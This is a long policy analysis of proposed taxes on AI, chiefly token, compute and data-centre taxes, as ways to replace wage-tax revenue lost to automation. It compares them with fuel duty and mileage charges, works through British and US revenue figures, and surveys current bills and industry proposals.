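A compute tax on hardware would be easier to collect. A few companies make most advanced AI chips, so a government could charge the tax when they sell or import them, as the United States taxes petrol at the terminal. But a British company could rent chips in a Norwegian data centre and pay no British compute tax. Most countries host few advanced chips, so they would have little to tax.

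Revenue from the tax would also fall as computing becomes more efficient, just as more efficient engines reduced fuel tax revenue. If better software lets one chip do the work of two, the government collects half as much for the same AI work. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, make this point about taxes on the computing used to train models. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes compute taxes, argues that they would fail even if AI did displace workers.

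Korinek and Lockwood treat compute and robot taxes as taxes on capital, so they would wait to use them until AI absorbs most of the economy's output. They make an exception for the economic rents of companies that produce the chips.

### How a token tax would work

AI companies already charge many customers by the token, a small piece of text or data that is often a word or part of one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a surcharge to that bill at the point of sale. If the rate is 10 per cent and a customer uses £100 of tokens, the AI company owes the government £10. Only companies above a revenue threshold would pay.

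They claim two main advantages over robot taxes. The first is enforcement. An AI company might report fewer tokens to the government than it bills to customers, or secretly use a cheaper model than the one it declares. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model check its reports in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own logs.
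2. If it can't verify the count, the government charges for the average use of that type of model. They borrow this idea from Norway, which has used standard values to tax oil.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

The other advantage of a token tax is that governments would charge it where the customer is, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre to a low-tax country. Countries with no AI companies of their own would also collect revenue.

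The location argument is strong, and VAT on foreign digital services already works in a similar way. The enforcement argument is weaker. Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes as highly auditable, but they describe the first two stages as unsolved problems, which leaves only the third. Companies would resist that stage because it exposes trade secrets. Some AI companies also own the data centres that run their models, so they would in effect be checking themselves.

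A tax set as a percentage of the price doesn't need most of this, though, because the tax office only has to know how much the customer paid, which it already checks for VAT. Token counts matter if the government charges a fixed amount per token, or if a company sells AI as part of a subscription with no separate price.

### What would one lost job bring in?

Suppose an AI service replaces a British worker on £30,000 and uses 500 million tokens a year, at £10 per million. Token prices vary widely, so £10 is only a round number. Another service replaces someone on £100,000 and uses four times as many tokens. A foreign company supplies both and pays no corporation tax in Britain. With a 10 per cent token tax, the government's position is:

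| | £30,000 job | £100,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance lost | £8,630 | £45,690 |
| AI bill before tax | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Token tax | £500 | £2,000 |
| Extra corporation tax from the employer | £7,060 | £23,060 |
| Net loss to the government | £1,070 | £20,630 |

The token tax replaces 6 per cent of the lost wage taxes in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. The net revenue is a quarter less, because the employer deducts the tax from taxable profit. To cover the whole loss, the rate would have to be about 38 per cent for the lower-paid job and nearly 150 per cent for the higher-paid one.

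A higher AI bill would bring in more token tax, but an employer won't pay more for AI, including the tax, than the £33,750 it saves by replacing the £30,000 worker. At that limit, the tax would raise about £3,070, still little more than a third of the lost wage taxes.

The same limit applies to the whole economy. In the severe scenario from Britain's official forecasters, wages fall by 20 per cent of GDP. If employers spent all the wages they saved on foreign AI services, the government would lose wage taxes worth 9.2 per cent of GDP, and a 10 per cent token tax would raise only about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

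The tax wouldn't save the job either, because the AI service costs £5,500 with the tax and the worker costs £33,750. The rate would have to reach 575 per cent before the employer had no reason to switch, and the tax would then raise nothing from this employer. Gordon and Patel make the general point that a tax that slows AI a lot shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

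### Tokens of different value

Tokens aren't a standard unit. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also depends on the language. A fixed charge per token would therefore tax some languages more heavily than others for the same message. It would also fall hardest on cheap models. Suppose a leading model and a small one can both do a job, but the small one needs more attempts:

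| | Leading model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1 million | 4 million |
| Price per million | £10 | £0.50 |
| Bill before tax | £10 | £2 |
| Tax at £1 per million tokens | £1 | £4 |
| Tax at 10% of the bill | £1 | £0.20 |

The fixed charge triples the cost of the small model and barely changes the cost of the leading one. A percentage tax avoids that problem but loses revenue when prices fall. If the price in the earlier example dropped from £10 to £1 per million tokens, the token tax from the £30,000 job would fall from £500 to £50, even though the software still did the whole job.

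Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because its revenue should hold steady as models become more efficient. In their example, a company halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens, and the token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose taxing a percentage of the bill. If competition leads companies to pass the saving on to customers, the tax falls along with the price.

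Lower prices could also lead people to use far more AI, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. If the price fell by 90% and use rose tenfold, a percentage tax would raise as much as before. Nobody knows how fast use will grow, so revenue would be hard to forecast. Irwin and colleagues would delay the tax until AI profits are very large, which would let cheaper AI spread first.

### Models on a company's own machines

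Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models for anyone to download. A company that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens, so a tax on token sales would raise nothing from it. Electric car owners who charge at home avoid taxes on public charging in the same way.

Most customers would save too little to make avoiding a tax on AI use worthwhile. At a rate of 10%, a company that spends £5,000 a year on AI would save £500 by running it on its own machines, which it would have to buy and maintain. But a company that spends £5 million would save £500,000, enough to pay several engineers. The large employers that replace the most workers would therefore find the tax easiest to avoid.

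Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware, to find companies that host their own models. That would be a large intrusion for a 10 per cent tax, and a tax office would still have to work out how much each chip had been used for each purpose. Companies could also run smaller models on older or less powerful chips outside the register.

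Companies that operate in several countries have another way to avoid the tax. A London bank's Irish branch could buy the tokens, do the analysis in Dublin and send the finished report to London. Britain would then have to tax the report or the bank's internal payment for it, and either would be much harder to value than a token bill.

A small country may also struggle to tax large foreign AI companies. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which mostly fell on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues hope that groups of countries could withstand that pressure together, and point to the European Union's success in regulating data and AI despite American opposition.

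### Should businesses pay?

Korinek and Lockwood would apply a token tax only to AI that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service, and would exempt AI that a business uses to produce something else. They rely on an old result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government does better to tax what people consume than the inputs businesses use to make it.

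Suppose a delivery company can plan its routes with AI for £100 or pay a person £105 to do it. A 10 per cent token tax raises the cost of AI to £110, so the company hires the person. The government collects no token tax, and the company spends £5 more than it needed to. If that person could have earned £105 elsewhere, the economy has lost £5 of output.

A tax on business inputs also builds up along a supply chain. A software company would pay it on its coding tools, an accountant using that software would pay it on their own AI use, and a bakery would bear part of both taxes through its accountant's fees. With VAT, each business reclaims the tax it paid on its inputs, so only the final customer bears the tax.

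Much depends on whether displaced workers find other jobs. If the route planner never works again, the delivery company saves £5, but the government loses the tax on the planner's wages and may have to pay benefits as well. Korinek and Lockwood accept a related exception, citing research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that finds a case for taxing technologies that replace workers when redistribution is expensive, even if the tax reduces efficiency somewhat. The tax would encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead, but this stops working once wages have collapsed.

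Such a tax also requires the government to know which technologies replace workers. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended a standard model of automation and concluded that any fixed AI tax policy is too fragile, because nobody yet knows whether AI will replace workers or complement them (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, 2026).

Irwin and colleagues want token taxes partly to remove the incentive to replace workers, but they too adopt the business exemption, so the employers in the example above would owe nothing and only consumers would pay. A household that spends £20 a month on a chatbot would pay £24 a year in tax at 10 per cent, so it would take about 360 such households to replace the £8,630 of wage taxes from the £30,000 job.

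A token tax that exempts businesses is a higher rate of VAT on one product. Taxing businesses too would reach companies that replace workers with AI, but it would also raise costs for companies that use AI to help the workers they have.

Politicians who propose token taxes mostly want businesses to pay. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in *The American Prospect* that big corporations should pay a higher rate than individual users. He says the current system rewards automation because the government taxes wages but not AI. The Tax Foundation disagrees because companies can deduct the full cost of wages from their profits. Both descriptions are accurate, since companies can deduct both payroll and AI spending, but only payroll is subject to social contributions and income tax.

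### How much is a token like a mile?

A token tax has some of the appeal of a mileage charge. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, just as every car already has an odometer. A token tax could be cheaper to collect than a mileage charge, because the government would deal with a few AI companies instead of millions of drivers.

Reporting only a total can also protect privacy. A tax office that sees only a company's monthly token bill learns little about what its staff asked the model, much as an annual odometer reading doesn't show where a car went. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to keep detailed usage records without revealing private information, which would require more trust than an invoice does.

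Miles driven are a better measure of road wear than AI tokens are of replaced work. A mile in one family car wears out the road about as much as a mile in another, while a thousand tokens might replace an hour of a lawyer's work or help a child with homework. Britain's forecasters think AI could help about three times as many workers as it replaces, so much of a tax on business use would probably fall on employers that kept their staff.

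A mileage charge also pays for the roads drivers use, which need less repair if people drive less. A token tax would replace revenue that funds pensions and health care, whose costs don't fall when people use less AI.

### Bills and proposals

American politicians and technology executives have made several proposals, most of them this year, and they would tax quite different things:

| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate |
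|---|---|---|
| Casar, House bill | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment |
| Sanders, Senate bill | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50%, once, paid in shares |
| Salinas, House bill | Electricity used by data centres | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Wyden, policy paper | Receipts of data centre operators | Not yet set |
| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | Token charges | 10% |
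| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in 2025 | Revenue from model use | 3% |
| OpenAI, policy paper | Automated labour, among other things | None given |

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, comes closest to the token tax described above. It was introduced on 6 August and went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its starting rates would apply when unemployment is 5 per cent or less. The revenue would pay for a new agency to create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

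Charging the higher of two amounts protects tax revenue when AI companies sell cheaply. If a subscriber pays $20 and uses tokens worth $100 at list prices, 3 per cent of the revenue is 60 cents and 2 per cent of the token value is $2. The tax under the bill would be $2, provided the bill values tokens at list prices.

Under the bill, a company that runs an open-weight model would also pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This closes a gap, but it has the same problem as the layoff levy, because the government would have to establish why the company used the model.

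Tying the tax rate to unemployment would raise revenue when more people need help, without a new vote. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up at a bad time for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI.

The tax would raise little at first. At the starting rate, each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, about a thousandth of what the federal government collects from taxes on labour. But a revenue tax collects money even before AI companies make a profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

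The Salinas tax would fall only on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that it should raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The tax is the nearest equivalent to a fuel tax, and would raise less as chips became more efficient.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June, describes its tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but in practice it would transfer half of three companies to the public.

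OpenAI's April paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and then "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor", as Angelo (2026) quotes it in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. This wording is milder than the call for a robot tax that it is often reported to be. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper names no rate or tax base, and a tax this vague is easy for an AI company to support.

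Weinberg and Amodei were more specific about taxes that their own companies would pay. Weinberg set the 10 per cent rate to roughly match employers' payroll taxes. Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes holding the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and deciding later how to spend it.

None of these proposals seems to have become law. In September, before the midterm elections, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Thomson Reuters that he was "not hearing anything" from Republicans about taxing AI. Casar's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, as will the proposed federal fee on electric cars.

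## Which lessons from fuel tax carry over to wage taxes?

Congress hasn't passed any of the proposed AI taxes, so politicians still have time to learn from the more than twenty years governments have spent trying to replace fuel tax. Some of those lessons apply to wage taxes almost unchanged, while others apply in reverse, or don't apply because wage taxes raise so much more money.

### A first replacement recovers only part of the loss

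Taxes on a product's replacement can raise much less than the tax being lost. Britain's mileage charge on electric cars, eVED, should replace about a quarter of the lost fuel duty, and the electric car fee before Congress would fill about 2.5 per cent of the Highway Trust Fund's gap. The OBR expects the tax on vaping to raise only about a tenth as much as the disappearing tobacco duty in 2030-31.

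Replacement taxes often raise little because ministers set them low on purpose. British ministers wanted people to keep buying electric cars, so they charged half the petrol rate and left out vans. Iceland's government charged every vehicle and expects about as much revenue as before.

AI taxes would probably start low for the same reason. Casar's House bill begins at 2 or 3 per cent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests why a government might hesitate to go much higher. In its model, companies supply less AI once it is taxed, which cuts the tax's revenue by roughly 5 to 25 per cent and leaves output at about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. A 22 per cent loss of output is very large and comes from a single model, but a government that believed even half of it would be cautious.

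The pattern may not hold for wage taxes, because governments don't have to start with a new tax. Britain had no tax on the miles that electric cars drove, so it had to create one, eVED. Most rich countries already tax profits and consumption and can raise those rates. Adding one percentage point to Britain's standard VAT rate would bring in about £11 billion a year, ten times what eVED should raise in its first year.

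### Tax breaks are hard to end

The Treasury forecast that Britain's 5p cut in fuel duty, planned to last twelve months, would cost £2.4 billion, according to NTIA's *What is road fuel duty?*. If ministers end the cut in July 2027, as they now plan, it will have lasted more than five years and cost about £12 billion. In May, when the government put off ending the cut, it also gave hauliers a twelve-month holiday from road tax worth up to £912 a vehicle, according to the RAC Foundation's *Fuel duty rise postponed* (2026).

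Tax breaks for electric cars have lasted too. In Australia, the industry first said a charge should start when electric cars made up 30 per cent of new sales, then within a year changed this to 30 per cent of all cars. New Zealand is a more hopeful example. Its exemption ran for fifteen years but ended roughly when the government had said it would, once electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about 2 per cent of light vehicles.

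The closest equivalent for AI is the American rule that lets companies deduct the whole price of data centre equipment in the first year. Leddy reports that two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Warner, want to end it for data centres. The break is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips and pays the 21 per cent federal rate:

| Deduction | Tax saved | Value today, at 5% interest |
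|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | $21 million | $21.0 million |
| Spread evenly over five years | $21 million | $19.1 million |

The company gains $1.9 million, or about 2 per cent of the price. An electric car owner, by contrast, pays no fuel tax at all. Other businesses can also use the first-year deduction, so the Tax Foundation argues that ending it only for data centres would penalise them and might push them abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, which opposes taxes on computing, would start by ending all subsidies for the industry and predicts that companies would build the data centres anyway. These breaks have critics on both left and right, so they may be easier to end than the fuel duty cut, which benefits every driver.

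They could also become harder to end over time. More electric car owners benefit from an exemption every year, and the owners of AI companies may grow much richer. Dynan and colleagues warn that if AI's gains go mainly to people who own capital, waiting for proof might rule out some policies as vested interests grow stronger.

### A rate that doesn't rise with prices erodes

Utah kept its petrol tax rate unchanged for two decades and had to put off some road maintenance in the mid-2010s, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Off Ramps to Fuel Taxes as Pump Prices Soar*. Britain, the US Congress and New Zealand have also let inflation shrink a road tax.

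With wage taxes, doing nothing usually raises revenue. Income tax is a percentage of pay above a threshold, so if ministers freeze the threshold while pay rises with inflation, a larger share of each salary is taxed. If a British worker earns £30,000 and their pay only keeps up with 2 per cent inflation, freezing the tax-free allowance at £12,570 raises their income tax from 11.6 per cent of pay to 13.1 per cent in ten years. British governments have chosen to freeze most income tax thresholds for a decade from 2021-22.

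The OBR calculates that if thresholds rose with prices instead of earnings for fifty years, annual revenue would be higher by 6 per cent of GDP by 2075-76. A full-time worker on the minimum wage would pay the 40 per cent rate by the late 2060s. The OBR expects that people would work much less in response, so the gain would be smaller than this.

Those 6 points are more than the 3.8 per cent of GDP that Britain loses in the OBR's severe AI scenario, but most of that extra revenue would not arrive in the same scenario. Thresholds linked to prices raise extra money only when pay grows faster than prices, and total pay in the scenario barely grows after inflation. The extra revenue would be larger if fewer workers shared the same total pay and each earned more.

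Taxes on AI could still erode as fuel tax has. The House bill to tax data centres' electricity sets a rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and 2 per cent inflation would cut its real value by about a third over twenty years.

The Oregon Legislature's draft bill *LC 258* (2025) suggests a way to prevent this. It would have the state's transport department recommend, every two years, a rate per mile that raises enough to maintain the highways. An official body could similarly recommend the AI tax rate that covers a shortfall in a pension fund. But legislators can ignore a recommendation, just as British ministers cancel scheduled fuel tax rises.

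### The simplest measure usually wins

Governments have generally preferred to tax something that somebody already records, even when a more accurate measure was available. Fuel tax began as a simple stand-in for road use. Most American states now charge electric cars a flat fee, and Oregon will let drivers pay one instead of counting their miles. Britain chose a yearly odometer reading over tracking cars.

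Somebody already records the sales and profits from AI, but robots are much harder to measure. Transformer describes a proposal by Oberson, one of the first academics to suggest a robot tax. It would tax employers on an imputed salary, roughly what they would have paid the workers a robot replaced. The idea comes from Switzerland, which taxes homeowners on the rent their own homes could earn.

An official can value a house from nearby rents, but no similar market sets a robot's salary. The economist Spencer Bastani adds that it is hard to tell whether a machine replaces labour or simply makes capital more productive.

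Tokens are easy to count, as Casar points out, but they are a poor measure of lost wages. A token tax could therefore be simple and still charge the wrong employers. Higher VAT avoids this problem because it doesn't single out AI.

### A charge passes more easily when few people pay it

Oregon's voters overturned tax rises on nearly everyone but left in place the mileage charge on electric cars. Taxes aimed at AI companies have the same appeal, because they fall on few taxpayers. Sanders's bill names only three companies. *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (Powell, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of British adults expect AI to contribute to unemployment.

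A tax on a few companies can't replace much of the tax everybody pays on wages. A tax on electric cars would eventually replace all the lost fuel tax if the rate were high enough, because the number of payers grows as fuel tax falls. A tax on AI companies can't replace all the lost wage tax, because employers spend less on AI than they did on the wages it replaces.

Replacing most of the revenue would take a broad tax. In the OBR's severe scenario, Britain would need a standard VAT rate of about 30 per cent. A household that now spends £12,000 a year on goods with VAT would pay £1,000 more for them. In Oregon, 83 per cent of voters rejected a package that included a petrol tax rise, which would have cost a typical driver about $26 a year.

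A charge may not last even if it has few payers. Two car owners persuaded Australia's highest court to strike down Victoria's mileage charge, and AI companies could spend far more on a legal challenge.

### A much larger loss

Fuel duty raises 0.8 per cent of Britain's GDP. On the OBR's figures, which are probably a little high, wage taxes raise about 18 per cent, or 23 times as much. At today's GDP of about £3 trillion, the amounts are:

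| Britain | Share of GDP | In today's money |
|---|---|---|
| All fuel duty | 0.8% | £24 billion |
| Fuel duty that eVED won't replace | 0.6% | £18 billion |
| All wage taxes | 18.4% | £550 billion |
| Net loss if wages halve as a share of GDP | 3.8% | £114 billion |

A government can cover a gap the size of fuel duty with money from elsewhere in its budget, and few people will notice. Congress does this for the Highway Trust Fund, with transfers of around 0.1 per cent of American GDP a year. A loss of 3.8 per cent of GDP, about as much as all of Britain's onshore corporation tax will raise in 2030-31, is too large to cover from other budgets without people noticing.

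### Profits can move, but governments already tax them

A car in Leeds uses roads in and around the city, and its odometer records the distance, but an AI company can serve the same city from a data centre in Virginia and report the profit in Ireland. Powell argues that Britain is especially exposed because the industries AI is most likely to disrupt, such as finance and professional services, bring in the most tax, while the leading AI companies are outside its tax base.

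The nearest equivalent to taxing miles driven is probably taxing what local customers pay, because customers are harder to move than servers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* varies the share of computing done domestically from all of it down to a fifth. In every case, a levy on digital services raises about 3.7 per cent of output, and a tax that customers deduct from payments to foreign suppliers raises about 3.9 per cent, while the domestic corporate tax base is empty. Some companies would still avoid a tax on customer payments by buying AI through a foreign branch, which is easier than driving without using local roads.

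Existing taxes on profits would recover more than half of the lost wage tax without any new law, whereas fuel duty has no similar offset. But this recovery depends on the profits, which may go abroad or disappear if competition forces companies to cut their prices.

### Pollution, hiring and the cost of support

Fuel tax discourages people from burning petrol, so losing the revenue as drivers switch to electric cars is partly a success. Cutting the tax early makes petrol cars cheaper to drive, and taxing electric cars early slows their sales. Both are good reasons to wait before replacing fuel tax.

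Wage taxes have no comparable purpose, and their main side effect is to make people more expensive to employ. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent. Moving some tax from wages to consumption or profits could therefore encourage hiring even if AI displaces nobody.

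Funding these programmes from general taxes instead of wage taxes would also weaken the link between contributions and benefits. Dynan and colleagues point out that Americans accept Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) partly because workers feel they have paid for them. Without that link, the programmes might lose some support. Drivers who pay fuel tax have no comparable personal claim on the roads budget.

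The switch from petrol to electric cars leaves the cost of maintaining roads about the same, but a government that loses wage taxes to automation must also support the people who lost the wages. In the Windfall Trust's worst scenario, that support nearly doubles the cost to the government. More generous support could cost far more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would take over $5 trillion, equal to nearly all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

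### How much time is there?

Oregon set up a task force in 2001 to study alternatives to fuel tax. The state ran two trials, opened a voluntary mileage charge in 2015 and will make it compulsory for the first drivers in July 2027, 26 years after setting up the task force. Britain's transport secretary proposed charging drivers by distance in 2005, and the country's mileage charge, eVED, starts in 2028. Hawaii will extend its mileage charge to all light vehicles by 2033, Bloomberg Government reports.

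These states and countries could act slowly because cars last well over a decade, so forecasters can count the electric ones on the road and see the loss coming. CleanTechnica's *Replacing Fuel Tax A Government Quandary*, which linked lost fuel tax to lost income tax, concluded that there was time to work out an equitable solution. That seems right for cars, but a company can stop hiring in a month, and nobody can count in advance the jobs it will not fill.

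Iceland needed less than five years, but it is a small and isolated country. Even five years might be too slow if wages fell sharply.

Powell calls this a "timing trap". Governments can't realistically make major spending changes before AI has visibly eliminated many jobs, and by then it will be too late to prepare. Powell's think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, has published scenarios ranging from no British job losses to eight million.

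### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The best reason to wait is that a government could then respond to what actually happens, as Dynan and colleagues argue. ITIF thinks the tax base will survive without any change. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a government should start to tax AI when office workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs. Office jobs usually pay more, so presumably few people would consider leaving them until AI had cut their pay a good deal. A tax before that point would raise the cost of a useful technology for little benefit.

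The "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, is one argument against waiting. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy discussion came only after the damage had become entrenched. It takes time to collect data, and more time for politicians to agree. Price and Suresh recommend changing the US tax code to rely less on labour income while the economy is still stable.

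Delay also makes a known shortfall more expensive. The OBR calculates how much Britain must raise taxes or cut spending to hold its debt at 95 per cent of GDP in the 2070s, given the costs of an ageing population:

| When Britain acts | Improvement needed, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| All at once in 2031-32 | 3.8 |
| Gradually | 7, in the final decade |
| All at once in the early 2050s | 8 |

The 3.8 here matches the OBR's estimate for AI only by coincidence, and these figures don't include a fall in wages. They still imply that waiting twenty years more than doubles the adjustment. But mass displacement by AI is far less certain than an ageing population, so the same calculation is a weaker argument for raising taxes now to cover a loss that may never come.

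Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by separating the measures that take years to prepare from those that don't. Britain raised VAT from 17.5 to 20 per cent in January 2011, about six months after announcing the increase, so a country that already has a VAT can wait longer than the United States, which would have to create a national consumption tax from scratch. International agreement on taxing profits takes years, and a state investment fund needs decades to grow. Governments have good reason to start these slow measures early, at a small scale, and to leave the quick ones until the evidence is clearer.

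Anthropic (2026) follows part of this logic in its economic policy framework for the United States. It would give Americans investment accounts now, because the accounts need time to grow. It would leave new kinds of tax, including levies on tokens or computing, until unemployment passes its historical peaks, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific ones. This delay would benefit Anthropic, which would have to pay several of these taxes, although it says it is willing to pay its fair share. If Congress waited until then to design a new tax, the revenue would probably arrive years after people needed it.

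### Taxes that switch on automatically

A government can decide now and act later by writing a trigger into law. Rep. Greg Casar's bill ties its tax rates to unemployment. In his announcement of the bill, the computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports it, says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers. Dynan and colleagues suggest buying shares for the public once capital's share of income passes a set level. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large companies' unusually high AI profits. The surcharge would start when signs such as a falling labour share moved together, and workers would receive the money as tax credits.

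Unemployment is the more familiar trigger. Statisticians publish it every month, and it shows when people need help. But it also rises in ordinary recessions, and it doesn't count workers who keep their jobs on lower pay. Anthropic would use it as the main signal and also watch wages, underemployment and the labour share.

The labour share is a closer measure of what the tax office loses, but the figures arrive later and different versions give different results. If Congress had set a trigger in 2000 for when the official measure for American businesses fell to 60 per cent, it would have gone off years before generative AI existed. A trigger at 53 per cent would have gone off this year, while economists still disagreed about the cause. A trigger based on labour's share of net income, which has barely moved in decades, would probably not have gone off at all.

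For a tax meant only to replace revenue, the cause hardly matters, since the government loses the same money whether AI or weaker unions reduced the share. A labour share trigger therefore suits a broad tax, and an unemployment trigger suits payments to people who need help. Britain could, for example, raise VAT by half a percentage point for every point of GDP that moves from wages to profits:

| Fall in wages, points of GDP | Tax lost, % of GDP | Rise in the standard VAT rate |
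|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 3.8 | 10 points |

A VAT trigger like this would work in principle, but fuel duty gives reason to doubt that ministers would follow it. Fuel duty is also supposed to rise automatically each year, yet ministers keep cancelling the increase. The trigger would raise prices just as many people were losing their jobs, when ministers would be most tempted to cancel it.

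Automatic payments have a different problem. Since 1970, an American programme has lengthened unemployment benefits whenever a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic's framework, the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Politicians overrode both this rule and automatic fuel tax rises in the direction voters liked, so an automatic tax rise needs more protection than an automatic payment. Using the AI surcharge to fund a monthly credit to workers might help, because a minister who cancelled the surcharge would also have to stop the credit or find the money elsewhere.

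### What happens if governments don't act

Road budgets offer a small preview of how governments might respond to falling wage tax revenue. Oregon's transport department has cut more than $500 million of spending since 2019. In 2026 the state's legislators closed a further $297 million gap by cutting spending and taking money from other transport projects, which keeps core services running until the end of 2027, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation. Utah let road maintenance fall behind. Congress used general revenue to keep the federal roads programme going while the government was already borrowing heavily.

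A government that lost wage taxes would probably also begin by cutting spending, but it would have to cut much more. Pensions and health care take up much of the budget, and people who had lost their jobs would need more support, so large cuts would hurt many people AI had already harmed. Even cutting all of Britain's day-to-day spending on education would save only about 3.8 per cent of GDP.

Governments can sensibly borrow to cover a temporary loss of revenue, as they do in every recession. But if AI permanently reduced revenue by 3 per cent of GDP, borrowing to cover the loss for ten years would add about 30 per cent of GDP to the debt before interest. The OBR already expects Britain's debt to be on a clearly unsustainable path by the late 2040s, even if the labour share stays steady. Investors who saw no plan to replace the revenue might demand higher interest rates well before then.

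Ieong and colleagues warn that countries which wait for evidence of mass displacement may be left with inflation, capital controls, austerity or default. If a central bank creates money to fund the government, it can push up prices, which shrinks the real value of debts and of people's savings. But inflation does little to reduce debt that is linked to prices, as about a quarter of Britain's government debt is. Countries that use the euro can't create money this way on their own.

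Inflation might be less of a danger if cheap AI were pushing prices down. The government could then create some money just to stop prices falling, although Price and Suresh advise caution to keep the debt from growing.

Greece, a rich country, has had to use last resorts. In 2012 it made private holders of its bonds accept a cut of more than half in their face value, and in 2015 it limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A country's own banks and pension funds hold much of its government's debt, so a default takes money from savers and pensioners as well as foreign investors.

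The warning about these extremes applies to the severe scenarios. In the Windfall Trust's mildest scenario, revenue stays roughly flat for ten years, so a government would lose little by waiting.
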